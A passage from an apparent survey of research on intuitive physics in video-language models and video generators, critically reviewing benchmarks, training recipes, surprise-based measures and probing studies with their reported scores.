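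Their larger analysis supports this account less well. They checked InternVL2.5-8B's descriptions of the 127 impossible test clips as well as its verdicts. Only nine descriptions got the decisive facts right. The model still called six of those nine clips valid, as the account predicts, but nine clips are too few for a reliable rate. The other 118 descriptions never mentioned the violation. The model's expectations may have shaped those descriptions, or it may not have perceived the event.

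The pattern was different for the hammer and the dominoes. InternVL2.5-8B correctly described 15 of the 41 clips in which the expected outcome did not happen, but it reached the right verdict in 14 of those 15.

### What training changes

TRAVL, the training recipe that Motamed and colleagues tested on ImplausiBench, changes how a model connects its frames:

1. Tracking software follows points on moving objects through the clip.
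2. One new component relates the patches within each frame, which helps to expose warped or duplicated objects.
3. Another relates patches in different frames, but only if they lie on the same path of movement. This helps to expose an object that jumps or vanishes.
4. Training adjusts these components and the connector, and leaves the vision encoder and the language model as they were.

The training set contains 3,482 clips and 19,708 questions. With TRAVL, LLaVA-NeXT's correct descriptions of impossible clips rose from 3.3% to 52.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 34.0%, so the new components added 18.7 points. But correct answers about real clips fell from 98.7% to 47.3%.

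Motamed and colleagues reply that the original score on real clips was misleading because the model had called nearly every clip real. They are right about that score, but a model that misdescribes half of real clips is also of little use for judging videos.

PhyAR, the recipe by Zhao and colleagues, trains the model to write down what it observes, explain it physically, and then give a verdict, without changing the model's architecture. It also presents the two clips of a pair in the same training step. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on PriorPair's test pairs rose from 13.1% to 45.8%, compared with 29.2% after plain fine-tuning. Matching the pairs correctly may matter less than it seems, because training with mismatched clips from the same category reached 42.9%, only five test pairs fewer than with matched clips.

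Both training recipes made the models more likely to say that something was wrong. The table uses d′ to show whether the models also got better at telling the clips apart. Its values come from applying the calculation from the reversed-video tests to the published scores. "Bias" is the tendency to judge a clip ordinary, and each entry gives the value before and after training.

| Model and recipe | Test | Ordinary clips correct (%) | Altered clips correct (%) | d′ | Bias |
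|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, TRAVL | ImplausiBench, two options | 98.7 → 57.3 | 10.0 → 84.0 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 1.8 → −0.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, PhyAR | PriorPair | 98.8 → 92.3 | 13.1 → 50.6 | 1.1 → 1.4 | 1.7 → 0.7 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, PhyAR | PriorPair | 97.6 → 84.5 | 14.9 → 51.2 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 0.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, PhyAR | IntPhys 2 | 93.5 → 45.5 | 6.9 → 56.7 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 1.5 → −0.1 |
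| VideoLLaMA3-7B, PhyAR | IntPhys 2 | 80.2 → 54.7 | 17.8 → 49.8 | −0.1 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.1 |

Most of the change is in the bias. The gains in d′ are small, and the one on ImplausiBench is smaller than its standard error. The estimates are rough, particularly where a model got nearly all the ordinary clips right, but they fit the transfer results. Zhao and colleagues present the IntPhys 2 figures as evidence that PhyAR generalises to new material, but the tendency to call a clip impossible is what carried over. Overall accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 50.2% to 51.1% for one model and from 49.0% to 52.3% for the other, which is still close to guessing.

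The training was still useful. A model that never reports a violation is useless as a judge, and the trained models wrote better descriptions of what had gone wrong, which a change in bias alone could not have produced.

A third remedy needs no training. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned TRAVL's training clips into a library of descriptions, event records and physical rules. For each new clip, their system retrieves the cases with the most similar physical events, and the model checks the clip against the rules for those cases. They report consistent improvements over direct questioning on ImplausiBench, IntPhys 2 and GRASP.

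### ChronoPhyBench

A model can also show its grasp of physics by predicting how an event continues. *ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets two tasks using real footage. In the first, the model sees the start of an event and picks the frame that comes next. The wrong options show similar scenes with, for example, a false trajectory or an impossible deformation. In the second, the model puts later frames of the event in order. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 25 models tested.

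| Model | Next frame, 3 options | Next frame, 6 options | Ordering 3 frames | Ordering 4 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 40.5 |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 68.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.5 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 37.0 | 25.5 | 41.0 | 23.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 41.0 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 8.0 |

Doubling the number of options hardly lowered the score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, while InternVL3-38B's score fell from 41.0% to 16.0%. Zhu and colleagues take such drops as confirmation that many models rely on language priors. But doubling the options also halves the score expected from guessing, so a model that was mostly guessing would show the same drop, whatever the reason it couldn't answer the questions.

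The drop from three frames to four is more informative. If GPT-5.5 placed each neighbouring pair of frames correctly about 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would order three frames correctly 72% of the time and four frames 61% of the time. Its actual score on four frames was 40.5%. Longer sequences therefore seem to add difficulty beyond the extra pair, unless the frames in those items were also harder to tell apart.

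Most of the errors that Zhu and colleagues illustrate are about timing. Shown a hairdryer pointed at some paper, a model skipped the first flutter and chose a frame in which the paper had already blown far away. That frame shows a possible event that comes too late, so a wrong answer here does not mean that the model accepted something impossible.

The benchmark also includes questions with the video removed and questions whose text contradicts the video. In one, the text describes a train moving from right to left while the footage shows it moving from left to right, and the model follows the text and predicts a collision. Zhu and colleagues report that leading commercial models often answered correctly with the video missing or corrupted. They suggest step-by-step reasoning as a remedy, because the small GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking beat GPT-5.3 at choosing the next frame. But the reasoning version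 of Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 1.5 to 2.5 points over the standard version on next-frame selection, and it lost eight points on ordering three frames.

### Learning altered laws from examples

In Sreekumar and Boddeti's benchmark, InPhyRe, models have to learn a new physical law from a few examples and apply it, rather than notice that a law is broken, which is the usual task.

When a moving object hits a resting one of equal mass and no energy is lost, the first normally stops and the second moves off at the first one's speed. In one of InPhyRe's altered worlds, the first object keeps moving as before. The model is shown up to three example clips with questions and answers. It then gets the first frame of a new clip and a description of the coming collision, and chooses from four options what will happen to an object's motion.

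Some open models that seemed to learn the new laws easily were taking the answers from the text of the examples. With three examples, Qwen2-VL scored above 90% in nearly all the altered worlds. Sreekumar and Boddeti then replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones and kept the example questions and answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of the combinations of model and world. When the examples contained only videos, nearly all models did significantly worse, and a few fell almost to zero.

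The same finding weakens one of the study's more positive conclusions. Several models rose to nearly 100% when given three examples of ordinary collisions. Sreekumar and Boddeti interpret this as the examples supporting the models' knowledge of physics, but copying the answers would produce the same improvement.

Copying works less well in two worlds where only red objects break a physical law, because the examples include both outcomes. Given two examples, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98.2% in a world where objects bounce off walls in an impossible way, but 15.6% and 10.7% in the two worlds with special red objects. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model favoured a wrong option, possibly the ordinary outcome or the answer from the wrong example. Sreekumar and Boddeti write that the commercial models failed in all but one of the altered worlds, but Gemini 2.0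 Flash's results do not fit that claim.

One scenario in InPhyRe breaks no physical law. A large, light object bounces off a small, heavy one, and the question states which has more mass. Almost all the open models did considerably worse on this scenario than on the matching one in which the larger object was also heavier. They apparently confused size with mass, so a low score on InPhyRe does not always mean that a model kept applying the real laws of physics.

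Inferring a hidden property is hard for newer models even when nothing unusual happens. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on Physion++, a set of simulated scenes. The model must infer a property such as friction from how the objects have moved so far, then predict whether two of them will touch. In each matched pair of scenes, the objects start the final phase in the same positions, but the property and the outcome differ. GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in 22.4% of pairs, about the same as random guessing (22.9%).

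### Tricks, silence and the look of generated video

Films are full of impossible events, so a model that has learned from them might take a vanishing ball for a special effect or a rendering fault. Bordes and colleagues tell the model in their prompts that the clip comes from a simulator and that it should judge the events, not the quality of the simulation. Motamed and colleagues give no such explanation, but their question offers "implausible" as an answer, which a model could choose even if it took the event for a film trick. PriorPair has the best control. A hammer can hit a pane of glass without breaking it, so a model that reports broken glass in such a clip cannot have been dismissing what it saw as a special effect.

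A model might also detect a violation and not mention it, as people often do when they describe a film. This is mostly not a concern here, because in all the tests of impossible clips the model is asked directly whether the events are possible. For the same reason, the scores are a limited guide to everyday use, where nobody warns the model that something may be wrong. An untrained model that misses a violation even when asked about it is unlikely to mention it in an ordinary description.

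The most serious problem for the trained models is that they could do well on the two-way question by learning to recognise generated video, with no knowledge of physics. In both TRAVL's training data and ImplausiBench, every generated clip is impossible and every real clip is possible. The trained LLaVA-NeXT called 43% of real clips implausible, so it had not learned to tell generated video from real video reliably, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much the look of the clips helped. ImplausiBench has no generated clips of possible events, which would separate recognising generated video from recognising impossible events.

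PriorPair shares the weakness in a milder form, since the correct answer for the altered clip is always "no". Three experts checked each pair for unintended visual cues, although a model may detect traces that people cannot see. After training only on pairs with missing outcomes, InternVL2.5-8B got 63.4% of pairs of that kind right but only 1.6% of the impossible ones. If it had learned to answer "no" whenever a clip looked altered, it should have done well on both, so this result counts against a simple cue.

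IntPhys 2 avoids the problem because its possible and impossible clips come from the same engine. This is one reason to take the PhyAR models' failure there seriously, although the clips also differ from PriorPair's in length, in style and in how much a model must remember.

A strong model can miss physically impossible events in generated video and can also report ones that people don't see. *PhyGround* (2026) compares grades from Gemini 3.1 Pro with those from people on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini gave a clip of a thrown frisbee the highest score for obeying gravity, while people gave it the lowest. In another clip, Gemini reported that solid objects were passing through each other, but people did not see this. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often Gemini is wrong, but a habit of calling everything normal cannot explain the second one.

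## Surprise in models that predict or generate video

The tests described so far ask a model questions in words, so its score depends partly on the wording, on its bias toward one answer and sometimes on who grades the reply. Measuring surprise avoids all three problems. Researchers give a model a possible and an impossible version of a video and compute how badly it predicts each one. This also works on models that produce no text, but it requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies do not provide for their closed models. The results below are therefore for open models, nearly all released between 2023 and 2025.

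### Prediction error as surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured surprise in V-JEPA, Meta's family of feature-predicting models. They took a short window of frames, usually 16, and did the following:

1. The encoder turns the first few frames, called the context, into features.
2. The predictor uses these to estimate the features of the remaining frames.
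3. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole window and supplies the actual features of the remaining frames.
4. Surprise is the average gap between the estimated and the actual features.

If p_i is the predicted value of feature i, o_i its observed value and n the number of features, the surprise for a window that starts at time t is

S_t = (1/n) Σ_i |p_i − o_i|.

If the model predicts 0.2 and 0.9 for two features and the observed values are 0.3 and 0.4, the surprise is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3. The window then moves along the video. Garrido and colleagues compare two versions of a scene by averaging the surprise over all windows. The model is right if the impossible version has the higher average.

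Surprise differs only slightly between impossible and possible clips. In the videos that test whether objects persist, it averaged about 0.570 for impossible clips and 0.560 for possible ones. It varied more from scene to scene, so the method works best on matched pairs, where both clips show the same scene.

### V-JEPA on the first IntPhys

V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the first IntPhys, where chance is 50%. Against the same chance level, it scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which consists of filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of features, and the language models Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than untrained networks.

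The language models took a different test, in which they had to identify in words which of two videos was impossible. Gemini did not choose a video in 10% to 15% of cases, which Garrido and colleagues counted as errors. Qwen usually gave the two answers nearly equal probability, so the wording of its replies does not fully explain its low score.

Untrained networks serve as a control. They have V-JEPA's architecture but random weights, so any success they have must come from simple visual differences between the clips. The table compares the average accuracy (%) of five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with that of 20 untrained networks.

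| Benchmark | Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects persist | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Objects move continuously | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall off a platform | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Objects persist | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Objects move continuously | 65.0 | 55.0 |
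| GRASP | Objects do not change direction by themselves | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Objects persist | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training did not significantly improve V-JEPA's results on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab. V-JEPA fails the InfLevel-lab tasks because they use altered containers, such as a cup with its bottom removed, and show the alteration in an earlier clip. The model processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it cannot retain that information. The GRASP failures on solidity and collisions are more informative, because they suggest that V-JEPA has learned more about single objects than about how objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues propose two possible causes: the frame rate is too low, or such interactions are rare in the training videos.

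V-JEPA needed little training data. The full HowTo100M collection contains about 15 years of instructional video, but a model trained on 128 hours of it, repeated many times, scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. A small model, with 115 million parameters, scored above 85%. The kind of video mattered more, since V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained only on the object-handling clips of Something-Something v2. Hiding random patches during training, instead of large blocks, lowered scores by about five points.

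Two features of the method make the results on GRASP and InfLevel-lab look better. First, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property, so the scores reflect ideal settings. They report that a fixed context lowers V-JEPA's scores only slightly. Second, the method pairs each impossible video with a matching possible one, which would not be available in real life. They also tested single clips from the private IntPhys test set, using the highest surprise in each clip instead of the average so that one impossible moment would count for more. The larger V-JEPA ranked an impossible clip as more surprising than a possible one 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the property, compared with 62% to 76% for people. A smaller V-JEPA did so only 58% to 60% of the time, although it was right on at least 97% of pairs when judged by average surprise.

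### V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues tested four predictive models on the first IntPhys and the harder IntPhys 2. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model's surprise was higher for the impossible clip. The human figures are for single clips, which are harder to judge than pairs.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
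| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

For most models, the main-set score is the best of about a dozen runs. If a model guessed randomly on the 506 pairs, its best score in a dozen runs would typically be 53.6%, and only V-JEPA 2 did better than could be explained by luck. On the 172 held-out pairs, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, which is less than two standard errors above chance.

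In the first column, Cosmos-4B, from Nvidia, also scored 85.4% on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2, even though it predicts future frames in a compressed form designed for reconstructing the picture. This complicates the conclusion of Garrido and colleagues, based on their comparison, that predicting abstract features is the key to intuitive physics. Abstract features may help, but they cannot be the only way to get a high score on simple scenes.

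Bordes and colleagues attribute the collapse on IntPhys 2 partly to memory. The models process short windows of video, and an object may stay out of sight for longer than a window lasts. The surprise measure may also be too coarse for complicated scenes. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plots V-JEPA's surprise frame by frame and finds almost the same curve for the possible and impossible versions of a scene. When the curves are that close, small irrelevant differences can determine which version has the higher average surprise.

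### Events that are possible but hard to predict

A model's prediction error can be large for reasons unrelated to physics. For example, V-JEPA's surprise spikes when an object rolls into view, because nothing in the earlier frames indicated that it would appear.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error depends on whether a movement obeys the laws of physics or only on the kind of movement. They rendered a ball falling toward a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

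| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The model would therefore seem to know about support in a test that used only the opening, but not in one that used only the platform. When Hristov and colleagues set a single threshold for calling a clip impossible, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform.

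IntPhys 2 balances its clips in the same way, so a model whose error depended only on the movement would score 50% there. That may explain some of the near-chance results. But V-JEPA's errors cannot depend only on movement in general, because V-JEPA scored 98% on the first IntPhys, which has the same design. The falling-ball test covers solidity and support in one family of simulated scenes, and V-JEPA was already weak on solidity.

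Prediction error also depends on how a video looks. Hristov and colleagues took 192 simulated videos of objects interacting and replaced each short window with a single repeated frame. The smaller V-JEPA 2 they used for this test had a higher average error on the frozen versions, although a still picture ought to be easy to predict. Darkening a whole clip or shifting its colours lowered the error. The encoder had access to the target frames in these two tests, so they do not strictly measure prediction of the future, but they do show that the error responds to much more than physical events.

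Averaging surprise over the whole video can also hide where it occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and frames in which each violation becomes visible, then compared surprise there with the whole-video average. They trained a small V-JEPA on recordings from head cameras worn by infants and young children and, early in its training, tested it on 150 pairs. The two measures gave different results on 43 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of those, the model was right only by the whole-video average, so the right answer came from elsewhere in the video.

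That model was close to guessing on both measures, with 44% correct on whole videos and 47% locally, so frequent disagreement is to be expected. By the end of its training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. Stronger models can also score differently on the two measures. A V-JEPA that other researchers had trained on similar recordings scored about 80% on whole videos that tested continuous movement, but only 54% when Xu and Cai measured the surprise at the violation itself. A larger V-JEPA, trained on about two million videos, scored higher at the violation (73%) than on whole videos (68%).

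### Denoising loss in a video generator

For diffusion models, the measure of surprise is the error in predicting added noise. Researchers mix a video x with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The number a_t sets how much of the video remains at noise level t, from nearly all of it to almost nothing. The model receives the noisy video x_t and estimates the noise, and its estimate is ε̂. The denoising loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over noise levels and random draws of noise:

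L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε̂‖².

A model that expects a certain kind of video can separate it from the noise more easily, so a high loss suggests that the video is improbable according to the model. The theory behind diffusion models makes this more precise. If p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the video, then

L(x) ≥ −log p(x) + constant.

The negative log-likelihood of a video, −log p(x), grows as the video becomes less probable. It is 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The loss is an upper bound on it, apart from a constant that is the same for every video.

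The loss is only an upper bound on a video's negative log-likelihood, so ranking videos by loss can put them in the wrong order. Leaving out the constant, suppose one video has a loss of 10 and a true value of 9.5, and another has a loss of 11 and a true value of 9. The second video is more probable but has the higher loss. Comparing losses therefore assumes that the gap between the loss and the true value is about the same for both videos. This is plausible for two nearly identical clips, but nobody can check it directly.

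The loss also depends very little on the order of events. *SIFT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open video generator, on 1,000 videos. Shuffling the frames barely changed the loss curves. A noisy video still contains a faint version of every frame, so the model can restore much of the video without knowing how events unfold. Any effect of time or physics on the loss must therefore be small, and even small irrelevant differences between two clips can outweigh it.

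### LikePhys

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) used denoising loss to test 12 video generators on physics. Its 12 kinds of simulated scene include colliding balls, a swinging pendulum, waving cloth, flowing water and moving shadows. Each has possible and impossible versions with the same objects, lighting and camera. In an impossible version, a ball might bounce higher than its starting point or a shadow might vanish. The model receives a possible clip and an impossible one with the same noise, and it makes an error if its loss is not lower for the possible clip.

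HunyuanVideo had the lowest error rate, at 43.6%, and AnimateDiff the highest, at 60.8%. Guessing would give 50%. Error rates varied widely by scene. Wan2.1-14B was wrong on only 13.3% of pendulum pairs but on 64.0% of those with a flowing river. For waving cloth, eight of the 12 models were wrong more than three-quarters of the time, so they were biased toward the impossible clips. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events are sometimes visually simpler. In one impossible version, parts of the cloth freeze, and still cloth is probably easier to restore than fluttering cloth.

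Yuan and colleagues had people rate generated videos for physical consistency, then compared the ranking of models by these ratings with the ranking by error rate. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, was 0.44. The error rate had almost no correlation with the visual appeal of the videos (−0.05).

They also ran the method on the first IntPhys, where HunyuanVideo picked the right video in 69.5% of pairs and Wan2.1-14B in 49.2%, both far below V-JEPA's 98%. A generator that does poorly on this measure may still have information about physics. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activations of the smaller Wan model. The probes separated possible from impossible clips with an average accuracy of about 81% across IntPhys and InfLevel.

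### YoCausal and its two indices

LikePhys depends on simulated scenes. YoCausal (Xie and colleagues, May 2026, revised October 2026) applies denoising loss to real footage played forward and backward. It uses 1,232 videos from four existing collections: 500 of everyday events, 132 of physics experiments, 400 of human actions and 200 of animals. Each of the 13 generators gets both versions of a video with the same noise, at ten noise levels.

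The Reverse Surprise Index is the percentage of videos for which the reversed version has the higher loss, averaged over the four collections. Guessing gives 50%. Because reversal also flips cause and effect, Xie and colleagues add the non-causal comparison from Leslie and Keeble's infant study. They divide the videos into causal clips, in which one event visibly brings about another, and non-causal ones. The Causality Cognition Index is the difference:

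causality index = reverse surprise on causal clips − reverse surprise on non-causal clips.

Suppose a model has a higher loss on the reversed version than on the original for 66% of causal clips and 58% of non-causal ones. Its causality index is the difference, 8 points. Xie and colleagues would attribute the 58% to the direction of time and the extra 8 points to causality.

The table shows the results for people and seven of the 13 models. The first five columns are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

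| | Everyday events | Physics | Human actions | Animals | Reverse Surprise Index | Causality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.6 | 91.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.6 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 58.9 | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 61.2 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | −4.3 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 36.8 | 77.3 | 66.2 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 37.6 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 38.0 | 53.2 | 5.9 |
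| HunyuanVideo | 25.8 | 64.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 52.0 | −0.3 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 29.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 34.0 | 45.5 | 5.4 |
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 27.8 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 46.5 | 41.2 | −5.1 |

People watched both versions and chose the reversed one. They answered "unknown" for about 20% of the videos, and Xie and colleagues counted each of those answers as half right.

The two LTX models have the highest Reverse Surprise Index of all 13 models, but their causality index is zero or below. LTX-Video-2B had higher loss on the reversed version for 58.0% of causal clips and 58.2% of non-causal ones, so a visible cause made no difference. Xie and colleagues conclude that such models perceive the arrow of time without understanding causality.

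Scores on the separate collections suggest another explanation. On everyday events, 11 of the 13 models scored between 26% and 38%. With 500 videos, guessing would almost always score between 43% and 57%, so these models consistently found the reversed clips easier to denoise. Xie and colleagues say that such models have learned local smoothness but not the direction of time, and so have either no preference or a slight one for reversed clips. But HunyuanVideo's score of 25.8% on everyday events shows more than a slight preference. It scored 86.5% on human actions, which is higher than the human score, although the everyday collection also contains many human actions. A model that could recognize the direction of time should not favor reversed clips in one collection and forward clips in another with similar footage.

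It seems more likely that the loss responds to some property of each collection, such as how its makers cut or compressed the clips. The LTX models may then lead the ranking because they respond differently to that property, not because they detect the direction of time better. Scores on the clips that people marked "unknown" could help check this. If those clips contain no visible evidence of direction, a model that relies on such evidence should score about 50% on them.

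### Does the second index measure causality?

Subtracting one score from the other removes anything that affects causal and non-causal clips equally. The difference shows sensitivity to causes only if the two groups are alike in every other relevant way.

Xie and colleagues checked whether the groups differed in the amount of movement and found a negligible average difference of 0.057 standard deviations. But clips with the same amount of movement can still differ in how irreversible that movement is, as the shattering vase and the cruising car do.

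The human results suggest that the causal clips do contain clearer evidence of direction. People identified the reversed version for 85.1% of causal clips and 76.4% of non-causal ones, and the 8.7-point gap is presumably not because they understand causes better in one group than in the other. Since Xie and colleagues have a human judgement for every video, they could compare causal and non-causal clips that people find equally easy. A remaining gap in model performance would be better evidence of sensitivity to causes.

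A model can also get a high causality index when reversed videos are usually easier for it to denoise. Wan2.1-1.3B scored 46.9% on causal clips and 41.6% on non-causal ones, a positive difference, although the reversed version was easier to denoise in most clips of both kinds. Xie and colleagues warn that the causality index is unreliable when the Reverse Surprise Index is low, so they order models by the sum of their ranks on the two indices.

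The differences between models are also small compared with the uncertainty. If about half the clips in each collection are causal, chance in which clips were selected would typically shift a model's index by about three points. Wan2.1-14B's leading score of 5.9 is less than twice that amount above zero, and its lead over the next few models is too small to be meaningful. The human lead of 2.8 points looks modest because people score near the top of the scale, where percentages have less room to rise. But a visible cause raised people's odds of being right by 76% and Wan2.1-14B's by 27%.

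### The captions and the causal split

The generators normally work with a text prompt, and Xie and colleagues gave the forward and reversed versions of each clip the forward video's caption. A reversed clip might therefore have a higher loss simply because it doesn't match its caption. When they repeated the test with an empty caption on three models, the Reverse Surprise Index fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points. For LTX-Video-2B it fell from 58.9% to 56.9%, so the caption accounts for about a fifth of that model's lead over chance. The causality index changed by 0.1 to 2.7 points and kept its sign in all three models.

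Gemini 3.0 Pro, a video-language model, classified the clips as causal or non-causal. Relying on it is a weakness, because such models often fill in the usual scene instead of reporting what a clip shows. But Gemini only had to detect whether a clip contained a visible cause and effect, which is easier than the tasks these models fail. Its F1 score was 82.8% on 60 clips that people had labelled. Half of those clips were clearly causal and half clearly non-causal, so its agreement with people is probably lower on borderline clips.

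Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B divide the clips. The rankings of the 13 models agreed with each other and with the original, with Kendall's tau between 0.67 and 0.69. But half of each combined ranking comes from the Reverse Surprise Index, which does not depend on the division, so the agreement on causality alone may be weaker.

### Agreement with human preferences

YoCausal compared its combined ranking of the 13 models with human judgements. Each model generated videos from 60 prompts that describe causes and effects. Forty people then compared the videos in pairs and chose the one with the more plausible causal interactions. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. YoCausal's ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with a standard measure of visual quality, so it does not simply favour attractive videos. Its correlation with LikePhys was 0.51.

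The published scores can be used to rank the models by each index separately. The Reverse Surprise Index alone agrees with human preferences as well as the combined ranking does (0.67). The causality index alone gives 0.36, which could be chance with 13 models. The human study therefore supports the first index, and adding the causality index does not improve the agreement. Model size may explain the link, since parameter count correlates with the combined ranking almost as strongly (0.66) as human preference does. Larger models may generate more convincing events and also have a lower loss on forward videos, without one ability explaining the other.

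## Where the evidence is lost inside the model

A model that describes a growing candle as melting may have received no usable evidence of the growth, which Sethuraman and colleagues call an encoding failure. Or it may have received that evidence and answered from its prior anyway, which they call a prior override. To fix an encoding failure, developers have to change the encoder, for instance by letting it compare frames directly. For a prior override, they can leave the encoder alone and strengthen the language model's attention to the video, or stop rewarding answers that merely agree with the user.

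Researchers can tell the two faults apart only by examining the model's internal calculations, which requires an open model. The results below therefore do not cover GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Linear probes and activation patching

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. If x is the list of activations for a clip, a probe for playback direction computes

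probability of "forward" = σ(w · x + b),

where w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on some clips and test the probe on others, without changing the model. A high score shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A high probe score does not show that the model uses the information. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) makes this point and describes how to test for use. Researchers remove the property from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A low score is also inconclusive, because the activations may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

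Activation patching tests use by transplanting activations from one run of the model to another:

1. Researchers run the model on a normal video and save the activations at some layer.
2. They run it again on an altered version, for example with shuffled frames.
3. During the second run, they replace the activations at that layer with the saved ones.
4. They check whether the model now gives the answer it gave for the normal video.

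If patching activations changes the model's answer, something in those activations influences the answer. But patching replaces everything the activations contain, so it does not identify which piece of information made the difference.

### Direction and camera motion in Qwen2.5-VL

Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For playback direction, they used 1,300 clips, each played forward and backward, and put both versions of a clip in the same set, either training or test. For camera motion, they used 1,600 synthetic clips that zoom in, zoom out, pan left or pan right. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

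| Stage | Playback direction (chance 50) | Camera motion (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 | 39.3 |
| Connector | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2 | 36.1 |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9 | 37.4 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4 | 32.8 |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

They conclude that the model encodes direction and later overrides it, but never properly encodes camera motion. The direction test used 400 videos, so random guessing would typically score 2.5 points above or below 50%, and the last two direction scores are consistent with that.

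Sethuraman and colleagues point out that the drop from 73.1% to 53.0% partly reflects a difference in what the probe received. In the encoder and connector, it received features for every time step in order, but in the language model it received only the activations of the last visual token. The drop from 67.9% to 51.4% inside the language model is better evidence, because the probe received the same kind of input at both layers. The researchers also warn that direction may survive in a form that a linear probe misses, and note that all their internal tests used one family of models.

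Another explanation is that the information moved to the words of the prompt, which come after the last visual token. Their activations could have picked up the direction in the earlier layers, before it faded from the visual token. The model does not write its answer from that visual token, so the result fits a prior override but does not establish one. Patching could test for an override more directly by inserting activations from the forward clip while the model processes the reversed one. Sethuraman and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

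The camera-motion result has a different weakness, which is that the researchers averaged the encoder's features over the whole picture before training the probe. Panning moves a scene across the picture, so the average may hardly change whichever way the camera turns. Averaging may therefore have removed much of the evidence. However, the model's own answers about camera motion were no better than guessing, so it made little use of any information the encoder did capture.

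### Two probes that seem to disagree

Han and colleagues also probed the Qwen2.5-VL encoder for playback direction and got 50.7%, which is chance level. The same kind of probe scored at least 85% on two V-JEPA encoders.

Probe design probably explains much of the difference from Sethuraman's 73.1%. Han and colleagues' probe averaged all the tokens, weighting each by its content, not its position in the sequence. If reversing a clip mostly reorders the same tokens, that average barely changes. Sethuraman's probe received each time step in a fixed slot, so it could compare early frames with late ones. The two studies also used different clips, but together they suggest that Qwen's encoder conveys direction mainly through the order of its tokens.

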